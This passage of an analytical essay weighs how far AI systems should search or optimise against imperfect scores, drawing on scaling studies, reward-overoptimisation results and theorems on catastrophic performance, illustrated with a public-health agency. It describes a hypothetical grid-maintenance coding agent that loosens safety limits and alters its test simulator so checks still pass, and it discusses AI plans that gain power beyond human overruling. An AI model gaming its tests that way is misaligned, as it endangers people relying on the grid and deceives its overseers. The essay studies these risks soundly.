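| 1,000 | 3.2 | 7.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 33 |

An agency that stops at ten draws would barely notice the useful plans it was missing. A useful plan that the source proposes once in 10,000 draws is as unlikely to appear as an equally rare power-gaining plan, so limiting the number of draws can't by itself let in one and keep out the other.

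A list written by people also leaves out any option nobody has thought of. More meetings won't necessarily fix this if all the officials have the same training.

### What larger searches have found

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) provided early evidence on the value of more draws. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues let language models attempt the same problem up to 10,000 times and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. On a set of real bug reports from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model also solved more of the bug reports than one attempt with GPT-4o, for less than a third of the price.

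Drawing more answers doesn't help if the source never produces a good one. On a set of competitive programming problems, 10,000 attempts raised the share that one small model solved from 0.02% to 7.1%, but the models in another family, Pythia, solved none. An average success rate can also make this problem hard to see. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

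Extra attempts help little if the system can't pick out the correct answers. On MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from 82.9% to 98.44%. But when Brown and colleagues chose the final answer by majority vote or with a reward model, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

Those models are now old, and searches in the autumn of 2026 went much further. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow (*Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, 2026). The model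 received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each (Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). So the October search was wide mainly because it covered many problems, rather than because it drew many answers to each.

The Navier–Stokes result is weak evidence that a search can find ideas people can't, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. A better example is OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. A list of approaches written by experts would probably have left out that construction.

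Searching widely is unusually safe in mathematics. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a proof checker as an "oracle" because it never accepts a wrong proof. The formal statement may still differ from the intended problem, but otherwise the score leaves little room for error, and drawing more candidates can only help. The health agency has no such checker, because it can't confirm a forecast of next year's infections before it acts. A public health plan might also give the system that found it authority over people, which a finished proof does not.

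### The pressure to widen the list

Successes like these give people a reason to let systems do more. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that this pressure will be hard to resist. A system that acts is faster than one that waits for a person to approve each step. It can also become more capable, because it can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time. An organisation that limits its system to a short list of options may therefore fall behind one that doesn't. A health agency has no direct competitors, but ministers will notice if a neighbouring country that restricts its system less has half as many infections.

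One reply is that people can widen a list gradually. The agency could start with five familiar measures, add five new ones, watch the results for a year and keep those that worked. The first additions are also the most valuable. If the options' values are normally distributed and the score measures them perfectly, going from five options to ten raises the expected value of the best one by 0.38 standard deviations, but adding five options to a thousand raises it by less than 0.002.

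This reply is convincing for measures such as clinic hours, whose effects show up quickly and which the agency can easily reverse. It is much weaker for lasting emergency powers, because a year-long trial may show only a drop in infections, and the agency may refuse to end it. Gradual widening also doesn't remove the competition, because an agency that takes a year over every five options will still be slower than a rival that tries a thousand at once.

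### When wrong answers are costly

Brown and colleagues treated a wrong answer as no worse than no answer, which makes drawing more answers look harmless. Stroebl and colleagues penalized wrong answers. They had models write 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They then drew programs at random until one passed the standard tests or they had made K attempts. A program that passed and was correct earned 1 point. A program that passed but failed a more thorough set of tests lost between 0 and 8 points, and finding nothing earned 0.

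With a penalty of 4 points, the best K was five or fewer for all four models, even though computation carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was not to try at all.

Suppose each draw has probability a of being correct and passing, and probability b of being wrong and passing. If a wrong answer costs c, the expected reward for one task is

(a − c·b)/(a + b) · [1 − (1 − a − b)^K].

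The number of attempts, K, appears only in the square brackets, which are never negative, so for a single task it is best either to keep drawing or not to start. A limited number of draws becomes best when someone has to choose one K for a mix of easy and hard tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a = 50% and b = 1%, and half are hard, with a = 1% and b = 2%. With c = 4, the average reward is 0.20 for one draw, 0.30 for three, 0.14 for ten and slightly below zero for twenty. A few draws solve nearly all the easy tasks, and after that most of the programs that pass are wrong answers to hard tasks.

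If the health agency's first forty proposals all fail a check and the forty-first passes, the problem is probably hard, and the agency should trust that plan less than one that passed on the first attempt.

Stroebl and colleagues did not measure how much harm a wrong answer does in any real use. Iyengar instead tries to find the best amount of search from data, using a method called SPLIT. The method needs a pilot, typically 8 to 64 attempts at each of a set of similar tasks, with every attempt marked right or wrong. SPLIT then estimates how many answers to draw, which models to use and how much to spend on checking. On new tasks, the best version of SPLIT in each setting came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule that Iyengar tried fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting.

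The best amount of checking varied just as much. When an AI agent had only one attempt at fixing a bug, filtering out doubtful fixes cut its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some good fixes that had no replacements. With four or more attempts, a fairly strict filter was worthwhile. Using nine AI judges instead of one raised success by up to 4.8 points on difficult science questions, but made almost no difference on math problems, where a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. *NOVA* (2026) uses a deliberately simple model of AI-driven discovery and concludes that people should check each candidate more thoroughly when invalid candidates are common or new valid ones are scarce.

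SPLIT works because the pilot tasks resemble the later ones. Its formal guarantee is far weaker than its results. In one experiment with 70 pilot tasks and 70 new ones, the guarantee would have allowed a loss of more than 60 percentage points. To run its own pilot, the health agency would have to carry out dozens of plans in each of dozens of similar epidemics and record how each plan turned out.

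### How much would a safe score need to contain?

These experiments concern answers that are either right or wrong. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a system that can bring about a vast range of outcomes. The system knows the exact probability of every outcome under every policy and follows the policy with the highest expected score. This is the health agency's loop with a perfect predictor and a full search. People have to set the scoring rule before the system learns about its surroundings.

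Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two reference values. One of these, the contemporary value V₀, is the best expected true value of a policy chosen with no information about the world or about what people want. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network, which will fall over and lie there, useless but doing little damage.

The primordial value, V̄, is the best expected true value that a system can achieve by fully optimising a score chosen with no such information. A superintelligent robot given a random score would do everything it could to maximise it, and might leave the world unrecognisable. This is usually far worse than the robot falling over. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, V†, somewhere between the two values.

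Theorem 1 gives a minimum for how much a safe score must contain. Let I be the number of bits of information that the score carries about true values. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which a capable system could bring it about, averaged over the worlds it might face, and p is the largest attainability of any outcome. Let σ̄ be the standard deviation of true value when a system optimises the unrelated score. If performance is at least V†, and true values are independent of one another and of what is attainable, then

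I ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here D(x ‖ y) is the KL divergence between two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities x and y:

D(x ‖ y) = x log₂(x/y) + (1 − x) log₂((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

The paper's toy case, in which every outcome is either safe or unsafe, shows where the two factors come from. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one outcome in 1,000 is safe and one in a million is attainable, but that 95% of policies lead to safe outcomes, because most random actions leave the world much as it was. The people writing the score don't know which outcomes will be attainable.

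Marklund and colleagues represent this uncertainty by randomly assigning each outcome one of a million labels. One label is then drawn at random, only outcomes with that label are attainable, and the system brings about the one that scores highest. For the score to work whichever label is drawn, it must rank a safe outcome first within nearly every label. To raise the chance of a safe outcome from 0.1%, the rate for a random score, to 90%, the score needs at least D(0.9 ‖ 0.001), or about 8.5 bits, per label. For a million labels, this is about 8.5 million bits.

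That is only about a megabyte. But each comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, so even the 300,000 comparisons in the largest experiment by Aouad and colleagues would not provide nearly enough information on their own. A score built on a language model can also use what the model has learned from human writing. The requirement grows in proportion to 1/p, so if only one outcome in a trillion were attainable, the score would need about a terabyte.

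A more realistic example in the paper is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes simulated tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so the tests still pass. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

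Marklund and colleagues suggest that a single outcome for such an agent might take terabytes to specify, and that a safe score might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The terabyte figure may be much too high because, by their own analysis, the score needs only enough bits to pick out a safe outcome, not to describe it in full. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, ten bits are enough, regardless of the description's length. Terabytes would be necessary only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

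Power doesn't appear explicitly in the theorem, but if true value includes people's ability to overrule the agency, losing that ability counts as one more bad outcome. The theorem then covers both score errors and power-seeking and can't distinguish between them.

### Are people's preferences really unconnected?

The theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent. If they were, learning that people dislike 100,000 infections wouldn't help you predict how they feel about 100,001. Real preferences about similar outcomes are related, so a score that generalises sensibly needs far less information.

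Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and partly address it. In theorem 2, they sort outcomes into groups with the same true value, but there is still no connection between groups. The bound keeps its form, except that p is now the attainability of a whole group. They then consider a world without chance in which similar outcomes are equally attainable, meaning the system can reach either every outcome in a group or none of them. Grouping then leaves p unchanged, so the score needs as much information as before.

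This answer depends heavily on the assumption that either all of a group's outcomes are attainable or none are. Suppose instead that each group contains ten million outcomes, each independently attainable with probability one in a million. The system can then almost certainly reach at least one outcome in every group, so p is close to 1 and the 8.5 million bits shrink to 8.5 bits.

Real cases fall somewhere in between. "Almost no infections" is a large group of outcomes that the agency might reach through a vaccine, a drug or better ventilation, and the failure of one method doesn't rule out the others. The groups are also connected, since people who dislike deaths from flu also dislike deaths from measles. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a simple handwritten score under full search, but much weaker evidence against a score based on a broad model of human preferences.

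### Why a little search can help

A flawed score can still be useful if the system doesn't optimise it too hard. Marklund and colleagues prove this in theorem 3 (Goldilocks' Law). They start with the set of best uninformed policies, all equally likely, and favour the higher-scoring ones with the same exponential weights as soft best-of-n. The number λ, like b in soft best-of-n, controls how hard the system optimises.

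The theorem holds no matter how few bits the score is allowed to contain. If the starting policies might differ in true value, some score within that limit, combined with some λ above zero, gives a higher expected true value than V₀.

For the proof, Marklund and colleagues use a score equal to a small multiple k of the true value, plus independent noise. As λ starts to rise from zero, expected true value changes at the rate

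k · E[variance of true value among the starting policies].

This is positive, so a small enough first step must help. But the proof doesn't show how large the gain is or how long it lasts, and a score with very little information may yield only a tiny improvement. The proof also requires a suitable score, because one that tended to rank bad policies above good ones would do harm from the start.

An invented example shows how the same score can help at first and then do harm. Suppose 95% of draws lead to one ordinary outcome with a true value of 1, and each of the rest leads to a different strange outcome with a true value of 0. Each outcome's score is a tenth of its true value plus a random error, drawn separately for each outcome, with a standard deviation of 1.

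| Draws | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.953 |
| 10 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.22 |

Two draws give the best result, but it is only slightly better than with one, and further draws make it worse. The ordinary outcome has the same error every time it is drawn, but each strange outcome has its own. In 100 draws, about five outcomes are strange, and usually at least one of them has a more favorable error than the ordinary outcome. If the error were independent for every draw, this decline wouldn't occur, because each repeated draw of the ordinary outcome would also get a new error.

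### How bad is catastrophic?

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) replaced both reference values in November. They now call their earlier definition, based on the pursuit of an unrelated goal, "problematic" because it relies on far from obvious facts about what a system pursuing such a goal would achieve.

The new upper reference point is the baseline value, the expected true value if nobody deploys the system. The lower one is the orthogonal value, the expected true value of a course of events that is unrelated to human preferences and has the shortest possible description as a computer program.

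The main illustration is the video game Minecraft, where players build with blocks. Suppose a person has spent a long time building a city. A program can fill the world with random blocks in about 12 symbols, not counting the standard wrapping. A program that short almost certainly can't describe a fine city, so the orthogonal value is that of a world in which the person's work is gone. It almost certainly can't describe the worst possible city either, which might be one where every building looks like a giant spider if the person has a phobia of spiders. The orthogonal value is therefore very bad, but much better than the value a malicious system would produce.

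If V∅ is the baseline value and V⊥ the orthogonal value, performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, when

V ≤ η·V⊥ + (1 − η)·V∅.

In a simple grid game that Marklund and colleagues work out exactly, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is zero. Performance of 3.9 is halfway between the two, so it would be catastrophic to degree 0.5. A robot that knocks over a vase might lower the value from 7.8 to 7.7, about 1% of the way to zero.

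This is an improvement for the health agency, because it distinguishes a wasted vaccination budget from the loss of everything that public institutions have achieved. But V is an average over all possible outcomes, so a 1% chance of falling all the way to the orthogonal value gets the same rating as a certain loss of 1% of the gap. Many people would accept the certain loss and refuse the gamble, and a rare plan for lasting emergency powers is much more like the gamble.

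### Three different limits

The research gives three different reasons to stop searching, each of which requires its own information.

| Reason to stop | Best amount of search | What the agency would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The score is inaccurate | The point where further draws do more harm through errors than good | The true values of many chosen plans |
| There is little preference data | A KL divergence that grows with the logarithm of the relevant data | How far past comparisons apply to this choice |
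| The source proposes harmful plans | At most the acceptable risk divided by the rate of harmful plans | That rate, and how bad the plans are |

The experiments of Gao and colleagues, Stroebl and colleagues, and Iyengar belong in the first row. These researchers could find a best amount of search only because they had a second measure to treat as the truth, and the agency has no such measure.

The rule in the second row comes from Aouad and colleagues, who recommend that the permitted divergence grow like ln(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is now the share of possible answers that are relevant to a new question. This describes how the divergence should grow but doesn't give a specific value. Their upper limit on the gain depends on ln(pM), while the method they prove to work depends on ln(p√M), apart from constants. With 300,000 comparisons that are all relevant, those two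 expressions correspond to about 800,000 and 1,500 draws.

The third reason to stop can conflict with the other two, because it applies even with a perfect score and unlimited data. Suppose true values are normally distributed, the source produces a disastrous plan once in 10,000 draws, and the system picks that plan whenever it comes up. If the disaster loses 100 standard deviations of ordinary value, the best number of draws is about 40. That number falls to 6 if the source produces such plans ten times as often, and rises to about 300 if it produces them a tenth as often. If the disaster loses 10,000 standard deviations, even a single draw does more harm than good on average, and the agency shouldn't use that source at all.

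Theorem 3 proves that some helpful λ exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. The information needed to choose λ is also hardest to get when it matters most. In the first outbreak of an unknown disease, the agency has no pilot to learn from, past comparisons may not apply, and officials may propose emergency powers far more often than usual. Nobody can reliably measure how bad it would be for the public to permanently lose its ability to overrule the agency.

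In this example, searching too much is worse than searching too little. Going from 40 draws to 400 adds about 0.8 standard deviations of ordinary value, but it raises the chance of picking the disastrous plan from 0.4% to 3.9%. An agency that doesn't know the best number of draws therefore has good reason to stop early, unless it expects a rare breakthrough and has a way to recognise one.
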